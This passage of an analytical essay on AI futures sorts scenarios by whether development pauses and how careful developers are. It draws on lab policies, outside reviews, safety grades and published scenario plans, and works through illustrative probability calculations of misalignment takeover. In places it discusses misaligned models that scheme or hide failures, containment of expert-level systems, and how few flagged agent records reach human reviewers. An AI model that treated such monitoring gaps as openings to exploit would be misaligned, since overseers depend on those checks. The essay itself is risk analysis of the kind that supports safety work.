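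I think Anthropic is right that stopping alone would achieve little once it has lost its lead, but every company can make the same argument. Suppose three companies are level and each has adopted Anthropic's policy. None is clearly ahead, so each has to delay only if both of its rivals can make strong safety arguments. If at most one of the three can, none of them has promised to delay, even if all three would prefer to slow down together. The second promise could help to preserve a situation where companies can already make strong safety arguments, but it doesn't create that situation.

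The policy also doesn't stop Anthropic from doing more than it promises. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the company made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and its six-week delay in November was one such voluntary step. On paper Anthropic now looks like a rushed reasonable developer, but a careless company could adopt the same policy and give the same reasons, so we can't tell the two apart from the wording alone.

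### Reports and outside reviews

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with commitments to disclose more. It has promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparison with rivals, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. In some cases an outside organisation must review the report.

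In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR disagreed about how close the models were to danger, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so an outside reviewer could publicly contradict the company on an important question.

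Readers can't check much of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive private data but removed most of the evidence they found most informative from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason, but it also means that outsiders can have trouble telling whether secrecy protects the public or the company's lead.

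### Independent gradings

The broadest comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, which asks a panel of experts to grade the leading companies. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. Three of the nine companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

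In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The reviewers also found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, the kind of promise that would matter most in a race.

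These grades measure caution about misalignment only indirectly. They cover governance and transparency as well as technical work, and the reviewers also considered harms such as the military use of AI. For the December 2025 edition, the panel used public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies, according to Fortune (2025). A company that publishes a lot can therefore score higher than one that is equally careful in private. That edition's existential safety category is more relevant here, and every company got a D or an F in it. The grades are more useful for ranking developers than for judging whether even the best one is careful enough.

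### Spending and delays

Actions that take effort or sacrifice are harder to fake than promises, but they still need interpreting. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems while it delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That number shows effort, but it may also reflect how many problems had built up beforehand. A company's actions are easier to judge against a goal it set in advance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. This is good evidence of competence, but the work protects against misuse by people and is little evidence of the model's own aims.

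Holding back a model costs revenue, so it is a better sign of will. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead many times. In his reply to Calvin, he cited a delay to its Mythos model and its support for export controls. thezvi accepts that such choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company into several of them. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company delayed a model because it was dangerous, because it wasn't ready, or because somebody insisted.

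Occasionally a company reveals how long it thinks it can delay. In November 2026 Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, so that AI doesn't speed up its own development too quickly. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, which it may lengthen over time.

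## The published classifications and what they assume

The best-known classifications of AI futures mostly cover what governments will do. To sort their scenarios into the four combinations of pausing and caution, readers have to infer how careful the developers are. Several scenarios don't fit any of the four, usually because the questions of pausing and caution rest on assumptions that may not hold.

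### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher use four scenarios to organise about 400 research questions. In one of them, Off Switch and Halt, countries build an Off Switch: the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments might later use it to impose a Halt, stopping frontier development until there is good reason to think it can continue without a catastrophe. The Halt might last decades.

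In US National Project, the American government becomes heavily involved in AI development, tries to keep the technology from its rivals, and races to build superintelligence first. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies leading AI development and little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers threaten to interfere with each other's AI projects, and these threats keep AI below a dangerous level without an agreement.

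Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers. One is "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| **US National Project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Mid | Mid |
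| **Threat of Sabotage** | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher say that these ratings follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. In the loss-of-control column, a Halt is rated low almost by definition, because it ends only when there is good evidence of safety. The national project is rated high partly because it races. Someone who imagined a slower and more careful national project could rate it lower without disputing anything they say about AI.

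The other columns cover dangers besides misalignment. Threat of Sabotage has a lower risk of losing control than Light-Touch but a higher risk of war, so a reader who fears war most might prefer Light-Touch.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls Barnett and Scher's report the broadest published plan and interprets it as showing that Off Switch and Halt depends on the fewest conditions. Having fewer conditions is an advantage if they are all about equally hard to meet. But a plan with five independent conditions, each 90% likely, has a better chance of success (59%) than a plan with a single condition that is 20% likely. Barnett and Scher say there is not enough political will for a Halt today, so they ask governments to build the Off Switch first.

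### The five plans in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, centers on the plan it recommends, Plan A, and sketches four alternatives. It expects AI to dominate the American presidential election of 2028, and the next president to carry out one of the plans in 2029. The table combines thezvi's list in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* with a few details from SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*.

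| Plan | Short name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Coordinated slowdown | The United States and China agree to slow down, and each can verify that the other is complying |
| **B** | Fight China | A US-led coalition sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| **C** | Burn the lead | The leader spends its head start on safety, under strong safety regulation |
| **D** | Race to superintelligence | Development continues at full speed under light rules |
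| **S** | Shut it all down | A global moratorium stops development |

thezvi describes Plan C as roughly the *AI 2027* scenario with a bit more awareness of the danger, and Plan D as the path the world is mostly still on. The authors of *AI 2040* are sympathetic to Plan S but don't recommend it, because they think a shutdown would be unstable and hard to win support for.

The letters don't match those in Greenblatt's 2025 list, which runs from Plan A to Plan E, even though Greenblatt also worked on *AI 2040*. His Plan E, with almost no dedicated effort, has no separate letter in *AI 2040* and would probably count as a version of Plan D there. His risk figures therefore don't apply to the plans in the table.

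### Two earlier classifications

Barnett and Scher list *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), by Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke, among the earlier work closest to their own. The paper compares three strategies: Cooperative Development, in which countries develop AI together under shared rules; Strategic Advantage, in which one country or alliance tries to stay ahead; and a Global Moratorium. Unlike the MIRI ratings, its comparison depends on how hard alignment is and how soon very powerful AI arrives. If alignment is extremely hard, a moratorium may be necessary even though one would be hard to arrange. If alignment is only moderately hard, the case for Strategic Advantage is stronger.

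Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, began with developers instead of governments. They were concerned with "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. They argued that AI could threaten human survival without reaching human-level intelligence.

They list five ways in which a misaligned system of this kind might come into use. The list works like a decision tree, with questions about whether a coordinated group built the system, recognised its power, recognised its misalignment, and deployed it willingly. The last column below adds the distinction between will and competence.

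| Type of failure | What goes wrong | What the developer lacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncoordinated development** | No coordinated group is responsible for the dangerous system | Perhaps nothing that any one developer could have supplied |
| **Unrecognised prepotence** | The developer doesn't realise how powerful the system is | Competence |
| **Unrecognised misalignment** | The developer wrongly believes the system has the intended aims | Competence |
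| **Involuntary deployment** | The developer knows the danger but fails to keep the system contained | Mostly competence |
| **Voluntary deployment** | Somebody knows the danger and deploys the system anyway | Will |

Most of the tree concerns competence, whereas public arguments about AI companies tend to concern their intentions. In three of the five ways, a company could cause a catastrophe while sincerely wanting to avoid it. The tree doesn't cover whether development has paused, although Critch and Krueger separately list unsafe development races among the social conditions that add to the risk.

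### Which scenarios fit the four combinations

The next table places the scenarios by their published descriptions. Its third row holds those that could involve either careful or careless developers.

| | No pause | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Careless developers** | Light-Touch, Plan D | No clear example |
| **Careful developers** | Plan C | Plan A, Off Switch and Halt |
| **Could be either** | US National Project, Strategic Advantage | Threat of Sabotage, Plan S, Global Moratorium |

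Plan B and Cooperative Development are missing because it isn't clear which column they belong in. Plan B slows China's developers and leaves the American side free to continue. It becomes a pause of the whole frontier only if the coalition uses the time it has gained to slow down too. Countries that develop AI cooperatively might go slowly, or might pool their resources and go faster.

US National Project is in the third row because a single government project could more easily impose safeguards on everyone involved, but would also be in an arms race. Which of these mattered more would depend on who ran the project. Under Plan S or a moratorium, there would be no frontier development, so developers' caution would matter mainly if development restarted.

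Threat of Sabotage comes closest to the empty cell. The projects slow down because their rivals might attack them, so we can't infer the projects' will or competence from the slowdown. If the threats stopped working, a careless project would probably go back to racing.

An Off Switch that nobody has used is not yet a pause, because it delays nothing. If AI stops improving for technical reasons, that is not a pause either, because nobody chose to stop, although safety researchers would gain the same time.

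The empty cell doesn't show that a pause with careless developers is unlikely. People usually write about pauses to propose them, and someone proposing a pause will naturally imagine developers and governments using it well. A useful exception is the tabletop game in which a new administration lifted the limits and the race resumed.

### Who decides on pauses and caution

Scenario writers commonly have governments decide whether to pause and companies decide how cautious to be. In *AI 2040*, a president chooses between the plans, and companies keep training models under Plan A. But in 2026 it was companies that stopped training, although none of these pauses slowed the whole frontier.

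Governments can also require caution. If Plan C includes strong safety regulation, as SmarterX describes it, even a company with little will to be cautious would have to take some precautions. Kokotajlo described a more modest measure to 80,000 Hours, a rule requiring companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Such a rule would slow both careless and careful companies, but it wouldn't make either more competent.

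A government might also take over the companies. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement said that *AI 2040* leaves out this possibility, although the scenario has presidential candidates competing to offer dramatic ideas about AI. The reader argued that private ownership is hard to reconcile with a deal with China, because a government would have reason to make the deal only if it believed superintelligence was near and very dangerous, and a government that believed this would not leave superintelligence in private hands.

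The argument is too hasty, because governments allow private companies to run nuclear power stations under close supervision, and Plan A would do something similar for AI. But the fears that would motivate a deal could plausibly also lead a government to take over AI companies. The government would then decide both whether to pause and how cautiously to develop AI, and a company's record of caution would be little guide to how its models would be developed. Assessing a national project requires judging how careful the officials in charge are.

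### Developers that differ in caution

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades ranged from a C+ to several failures, which suggests that the leading developers differ in how careful they are. The phrase "careful developers" obscures this difference because it suggests that they are all about equally careful.

If four careful developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a takeover, the chance that at least one of them does is about 8%. Adding a fifth developer with a 30% chance raises the total to about 35%. Both worlds would count as careful in a classification based on the typical developer, even though a takeover is more than four times as likely in the second.

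The calculation exaggerates the problem if the careless developer is far behind, because careful developers might reach powerful AI first and use it to improve everyone's defences, or persuade governments to act. It is therefore more informative to classify a scenario by how careful its leading developer is and how far behind the nearest careless one is. Two scenarios with the same careful leader could have very different risks if the nearest reckless rival is three weeks behind in one and three years behind in the other.

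According to Axios, *AI 2040* calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly and safely. Plan A deliberately lets others catch up with the frontier, so that no company or government has a monopoly on powerful AI. But with more developers at the frontier, more of them could make a serious mistake. Barnett and Scher warn that when AI capable of helping with AI research spreads, more groups can do frontier work and a joint pause becomes harder to arrange.

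Plan A is meant to prevent this by limiting how capable anyone's models may be and making research public. But each country would still regulate its own companies, so the arrangement depends partly on the most lenient regulator, and on whether other countries notice and object when that regulator approves something dangerous.

### Futures that move between classes

A single future can pass through several of the four combinations. *AI 2040* begins with a race. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that after the deal, the United States and China raise a shared limit on capability during the early 2030s. They then stop for several years at roughly the level of the best human experts. In 2040, development speeds up again and AI systems start a takeoff.

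Barnett and Scher expect such changes, and include a diagram of how their scenarios could lead into one another. A Halt might follow directly from the present situation or from any of the other three scenarios. A country running a national project might find its strategy too dangerous and look for another. Even Threat of Sabotage could develop into something like an Off Switch, because countries would need to monitor each other closely before they could reliably sabotage dangerous projects. Barnett and Scher also expect that what actually happens will be a mix of the four scenarios.

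People can support one plan because they hope it will lead to another. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers, and the honest conclusion would be to abandon anything like current methods. But he can imagine a lucky and competent humanity noticing the warning signs during Plan A and switching to Plan S. So someone could expect Plan A to fail if followed to the end and still think it improves the chances of survival.

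A pause on AI might also be temporary. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades before they ended.

These transitions complicate risk estimates because a pause's risk rating normally covers only the period after the pause begins. Suppose development races for three years with a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, and then a halt reduces the total remaining risk to 5%. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is about 19%, but a table of ratings would list only the final 5% for the halt. The MIRI diagram has the same limitation because it assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step.

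### Pauses and careful developers tend to come together

The gap between Greenblatt's Plans A and E measures the effect of a pause only if worlds with a pause are otherwise like worlds without one. The same is true of the gap between the two columns of the four-way table.

In Alexander's account, the America of *AI 2040* has extra foresight and determination and makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. *AI 2040* gives America this competence to show what a good outcome might look like, so any risk estimate for the scenario reflects an unusually sensible government as well as the pause.

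Kokotajlo's estimates have the same problem. His figure for Plan A is 15%, whereas he told 80,000 Hours that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. But his optimism about alignment depends on people carrying out Plan A "really well".

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the chance of takeover in each combination is as follows:

| | No pause | Pause |
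|---|---|---|
| **Careless developers** | 60% | 50% |
| **Careful developers** | 30% | 15% |

Here a pause lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if developers are careless and by 15 if they are careful. If 90% of the worlds that pause have careful developers, compared with 20% of the worlds that don't, the average risk is 18.5% in worlds that pause and 54% in the others. The gap is 35.5 points, more than twice the effect of a pause in either row.

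Subtracting all of the extra caution would be wrong, though, because a pause can itself make developers more careful. One of Alexander's examples is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which people can read for signs of trouble. A company in a race might switch to a faster method that leaves no readable reasoning. Under Plan A, it would gain little from switching, and monitoring would be easier. In the invented example, a pause that turned careless developers into careful ones would lower the risk from 60% to 15%, and the whole 45-point reduction would be due to the pause.

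The order of events therefore matters. Caution that existed before the pause, and perhaps helped to bring it about, would have lowered the risk anyway, whereas caution that developers adopted because they no longer had to race is one of the pause's benefits. A scenario that describes only a deal in place and careful companies working under it doesn't show which kind of caution is involved.

### Worlds that pause may be the harder ones

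Barnett and Scher assume in all four of their scenarios that alignment is a hard technical problem, that nobody knows exactly how hard it is, and that solving it may take decades. Keeping the difficulty fixed makes sense for comparing policies, because it shows what each would do in the same world. It works less well for predicting how worlds with and without a pause will turn out, because the difficulty of alignment may influence whether anyone pauses.

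Governments are unlikely to accept the drawbacks of a pause unless something frightens them. In Alexander's account, the American government seeks a deal with China after several "Mythos moments", alarming episodes that he names after Anthropic's Mythos model. If such episodes are more common when alignment is hard, pauses will be too.

A second set of invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Without a pause, the risk of takeover is 20% in easy worlds and 80% in hard ones, and a pause halves the risk in both. But frightening evidence is more common in hard worlds, so a pause happens in 40% of them, compared with 10% of easy worlds.

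| | Worlds that pause | Worlds that don't pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Share in which alignment is hard** | 80% | 40% |
| **Risk of takeover** | 34% | 44% |
| **Risk if the same worlds had not paused** | 68% | 44% |

Pausing lowered the risk by 34 points in the worlds that paused, but comparing the 34% with the 44% would suggest a reduction of only 10 points. With a somewhat weaker pause, the worlds that paused could even have a higher risk than the others, although the pause helped every one of them. Similarly, hospital patients are more likely to die than people at home, mostly because they were already ill.

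This bias makes a pause look less useful than it is, but pauses and careful developers also tend to occur together, which makes a pause look more useful. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a published gap between a paused and an unpaused scenario could overstate or understate the effect of pausing.

The same caution applies to comparisons between kinds of pause. If leaders moved from Plan A to Plan S only after research showed that alignment was far out of reach, as Soares hopes they would, shutdowns would happen mostly in worlds where alignment is hardest. Shutdowns might then end badly more often than slowdowns, even if shutting down was always the right decision.

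Alignment may not be harder in the worlds that pause, because the evidence that prompts a pause may concern what AI can do rather than what it is trying to do. A model that is extremely good at hacking could alarm a president even if it had exactly the aims its developers intended, so a pause that followed would be weak evidence of how hard alignment is.

Visible trouble may also be a sign that the problem is easier. If a misaligned model misbehaves early and openly, researchers can study the misbehavior and governments have a reason to act. If failures are hidden, as Kokotajlo fears, governments would see little reason to pause. Some of the worlds where the problem is hardest would then be among those that never paused.

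## How time and effort change the chance and speed of failure

Pausing and caution can both lower the chance of a misalignment failure. The basic argument has three premises:

1. Making a very capable AI system safe takes some amount of alignment work, and nobody knows how much.
2. The work developers get done is the time they have multiplied by the effort they make per year.
3. If developers build the system before they have done enough work, a misalignment failure follows.

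Under these assumptions, the chance of failure is the chance that the work needed exceeds time multiplied by effort, where effort means useful work rather than spending. A pause adds time, and caution adds effort. Developers in a close race tend to do less safety work because they fear it will let a rival pass them.

### An example with invented numbers

One unit of work is a year of alignment research at today's level of effort. Suppose the work needed is between 0.1 units (about five weeks) and 1,000 units (a thousand years), and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. There are four such steps, so each has a 25% chance. After x units of work, the chance that developers have done enough is (log10 x + 1)/4.

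Suppose also that developers have half a year without a pause and ten years with one. Careless developers keep to today's level of effort, and careful ones make ten times as much. All these numbers are invented. They give the following chances of failure:

| | No pause (half a year) | Pause (ten years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Careless developers (today's effort)** | 82.5% | 50% |
| **Careful developers (ten times the effort)** | 57.5% | 25% |

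Caution lowers the chance of failure by 25 percentage points with or without a pause, because ten times the effort always covers one more tenfold step. The pause lowers it by 32.5 points at either level of caution. The pause does more only because it multiplies the available time by twenty, from half a year to ten years, while caution multiplies effort by ten. A five-year pause would multiply the time by ten and lower the chance of failure by exactly 25 points.

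Each further year of a pause helps less, because only ratios matter here. The sixth year removes about 2 points and the twenty-first about half a point, whatever the level of effort. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during a pause. Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* that AI might protect people from these, so a long enough delay would do more harm than good. He thinks that, considering only this tradeoff, a delay could reasonably last decades but not centuries.

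### If alignment is easy or very hard

Caution removes the same 25 points in both columns only because the example is so uncertain about how hard alignment is. Suppose researchers learned which half of the range the answer lies in:

| | Easier half (0.1 to 10 units) | Harder half (10 to 1,000 units) |
|---|---|---|
| **No pause, careless developers** | 65% | 100% |
| **No pause, careful developers** | 15% | 100% |
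| **Pause, careless developers** | 0% | 100% |
| **Pause, careful developers** | 0% | 50% |

If alignment is in the easier half of the range, caution lowers the chance of failure by 50 points without a pause. With a pause it makes no difference, because ten years at today's effort is already enough. A pause can therefore replace caution, and caution can provide most of the benefit of a pause. If alignment is in the harder half, developers need both, because caution lowers the chance of failure by 50 points with a pause but has no effect without one. At the far end of the range, above 100 units, even careful developers with ten years would fail.

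Some disagreements about pausing are therefore probably disagreements about difficulty. Barak, who thinks good execution matters more than new discoveries, can reasonably put effort first. Barnett and Scher, who think a solution may take decades, would see little point in extra effort without extra time. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo calls the amount of work needed a "big unknown", but he thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. If those humans kept to today's level of effort, his view would imply a more than 50% chance that the work needed exceeds 10 units, which is more pessimistic than the example.

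The range could also be too narrow, since current methods may never work, as Soares suspects. If there were a 20% chance that no amount of work on them would be enough, the lowest chance of failure in the first table would rise from 25% to 40% and the highest from 82.5% to 86%. Caution would then lower the chance of failure by 20 percentage points instead of 25.

### From four risks to one total

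To get an overall risk, we weight each result by the chance of that class of future. The weights below are invented too, although the 15% for a pause with careful developers is within the 5–20% chance that the AI Futures Project gives Plan A or something like it.

| | Chance of this class | Chance of failure within it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pause, careless developers** | 50% | 82.5% | 41.25 points |
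| **No pause, careful developers** | 30% | 57.5% | 17.25 points |
| **Pause, careless developers** | 5% | 50% | 2.5 points |
| **Pause, careful developers** | 15% | 25% | 3.75 points |
| **Total** | 100% | | 64.75 points |

The total risk is about 65%, and nearly two thirds of it comes from races between careless developers. Making a careful pause perfectly safe would lower the total by less than 4 percentage points, because such a pause is unlikely. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from careless races to careful pauses would lower the total by 5.75 points, and moving them to careful development without a pause would lower it by 2.5 points.

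This calculation assumes that alignment is equally hard in every class, although pauses may be more common in worlds where it is hard.

### Whether work on weaker systems carries over

The example makes the doubtful assumption that a year of research on today's models is equal to a year on the models that might take over. Alexander thinks AI systems at the level of top human experts may be similar enough to current ones for today's imperfect alignment techniques to work about as well on them. He expects systems to become gradually less aligned on the way to superintelligence, as they act more independently, scheme more coherently, have more options that training never covered, and generalise in stranger ways. He thinks a method that works for superintelligence is harder to develop, and would give already trustworthy AI systems until 2100 to do it if they asked for that long.

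Suppose developers spend the first nine and a half years of a ten-year pause researching weaker systems, then have the same half-year with dangerous systems they would have had without a pause. If only a tenth of the earlier work carries over to the dangerous systems, careless developers fail 71% of the time and careful ones 46%. The pause then lowers the chance of failure by about 12 percentage points instead of 32.5, and it wouldn't lower it at all if none of the earlier work carried over.

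A slowdown may be better than a halt because research on systems that get steadily closer to the dangerous ones should carry over to them better. But during a slowdown, developers also have to work with stronger systems before they know how to align them.

Alexander proposes containment to address that problem. In Plan A, companies keep expert-level systems in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. If containment works, unfinished alignment work need not lead to failure, and the example overstates the risk at that stage. He doesn't expect containment to work on superintelligence, so it gives researchers more time to work on alignment but can't replace that work.

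### Whether effort can replace time

In the example, one year at ten times the effort achieves as much as ten years at today's effort. Research seldom works like that, because some steps can't start until others finish. The news site The Decoder reports a small case at Anthropic, where AI has sped up programming so much that human review of the code has become the bottleneck.

Suppose a fifth of alignment work takes the same time however hard people try, perhaps because researchers have to wait for long training runs. Ten times the effort on everything else would then make the work as a whole only 3.6 times faster. Without a pause, careful developers would fail 69% of the time instead of 57.5%. Even unlimited effort could make the work only five times faster, which would leave a 65% chance of failure. Kokotajlo goes further and thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence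 at the maximum possible speed.

There is little direct evidence about alignment research, but economists have studied a similar question for AI research in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If computing power for experiments limits progress, adding researchers won't help much. Whitfill and Wu, also cited there, tried to measure how well labour can replace this computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

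AI systems could add far more effort than humans can, and Kokotajlo's hope of finishing in time depends on that effort. But AI may help with some parts of the work more than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. If alignment research is similar, AI will finish the easy parts quickly and leave the hard ones.

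Raising effort tenfold would also be difficult. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Ten times that share would be 60%. Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative, and computing power is a poor measure of safety effort because some of the work needs people more than chips. Still, a developer that made ten times the effort would look very different from any leading company today.

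### Date of failure, length of takeoff and warning time

The speed of a failure has three measures: its date, the length of takeoff, and the warning time. Warning time runs from the first sign that people in charge recognise to the last moment when they could still act.

Suppose that, in a race, takeoff begins in January 2029, the first recognised sign of trouble comes in October 2029, and humans lose control in January 2030, which gives a warning time of three months. A ten-year pause before takeoff would delay all three events by ten years and leave the warning time at three months. Better monitoring that caught the problem in March 2029 would raise the warning time to ten months, even if the date of the failure didn't change. A pause that collapses after computing power has built up can even shorten takeoff.

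The length of takeoff depends on how strongly each generation of AI speeds up the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one generation to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

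With a reproduction number of 1.2, for example, the effects of an improvement would grow about sixfold over ten generations. That would take two and a half years with three-month generations and five years with six-month ones. A waiting period between generations, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days, could therefore lengthen takeoff even if the feedback stayed just as strong.

In the same model, the reproduction number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, so developers may get little warning of takeoff. Progress can also be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1. The pace of progress alone is therefore not a reliable sign of whether takeoff has begun.

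### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

AI systems have become much better at the tasks that make up research. CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce published results from the original code and data. Their success rate was about 20% in 2024, and they saturated the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Such tests measure what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up a company's work.

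In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much AI contributes to its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on Epoch AI's six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Raj reports that Claude models reached that level for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, AI at least collaborated, meaning that it did large parts of the work under close direction. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

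Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the index. Companies have no standard way to measure automation, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI to rate AI's own work. The index also measures a share of tasks, not speed. If AI leads a quarter of the work but everyone still waits for the slowest step, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

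Anthropic's own published estimates of its speed-up had been below 2 times. The technical report for its Opus 5.5 model put it at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's November estimate of about 2 times is relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the change, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI.

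METR's estimate could be too high because the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could also rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the work and had no confidence in the conclusion. Forecasters had expected less. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

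The episode also shows how late outsiders may learn of an acceleration. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump, with no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The first of those that METR described had finished training in July, about four months before METR published. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

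Staff inside the company have more information but can't read all of it. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Each week, automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work and passed about 50 of those to humans. A real warning would reach a person only if the monitors ranked it highly enough to be among those 50.

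### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A company can double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. Takeoff would be much shorter if each gain in capability produced a still larger gain in the next round. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human researchers or computing power. In their model it happens if

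(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability) > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is set at 1. On Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so the last term is 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point of capability raises research effort by more than about 15%.

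They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to an increase of about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then to smaller and smaller gains until the effect dies out.

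The fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes the conclusion look safer. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the authors think the effect has been growing, so the latest models could be above the threshold even if the average is below it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by November staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% per point, research effort doubles in five points, so if the staff are right and the newer model is less than five points ahead, the loop may already sustain itself. METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

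Two of the paper's authors describe its calibration as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The acceleration could also slow down and stop. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the parts it can't improve will eventually limit the speed of the whole process. Some gains also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

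The authors think that in the near term AI is more likely to speed up only tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than to speed up all tasks. That would be bad for alignment, which has no quick test for hidden failures. In the invented example, if AI doubled the speed of both capability and alignment research, developers would have a quarter of a year at twice the effort, and the chance of failure would stay at 82.5%. If it doubled only the speed of capability research, careless developers without a pause would fail 90% of the time.

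## No pause and careless developers

In the invented example, careless developers who never paused had the highest chance of failure. Some developers are careless because they don't believe in the danger or don't know how to deal with it. Others recognize the danger but take fewer precautions because they fear losing to a rival. A simple model from 2013 shows how far competition alone can lower caution, even among teams that understand the danger perfectly.

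### A model of the race

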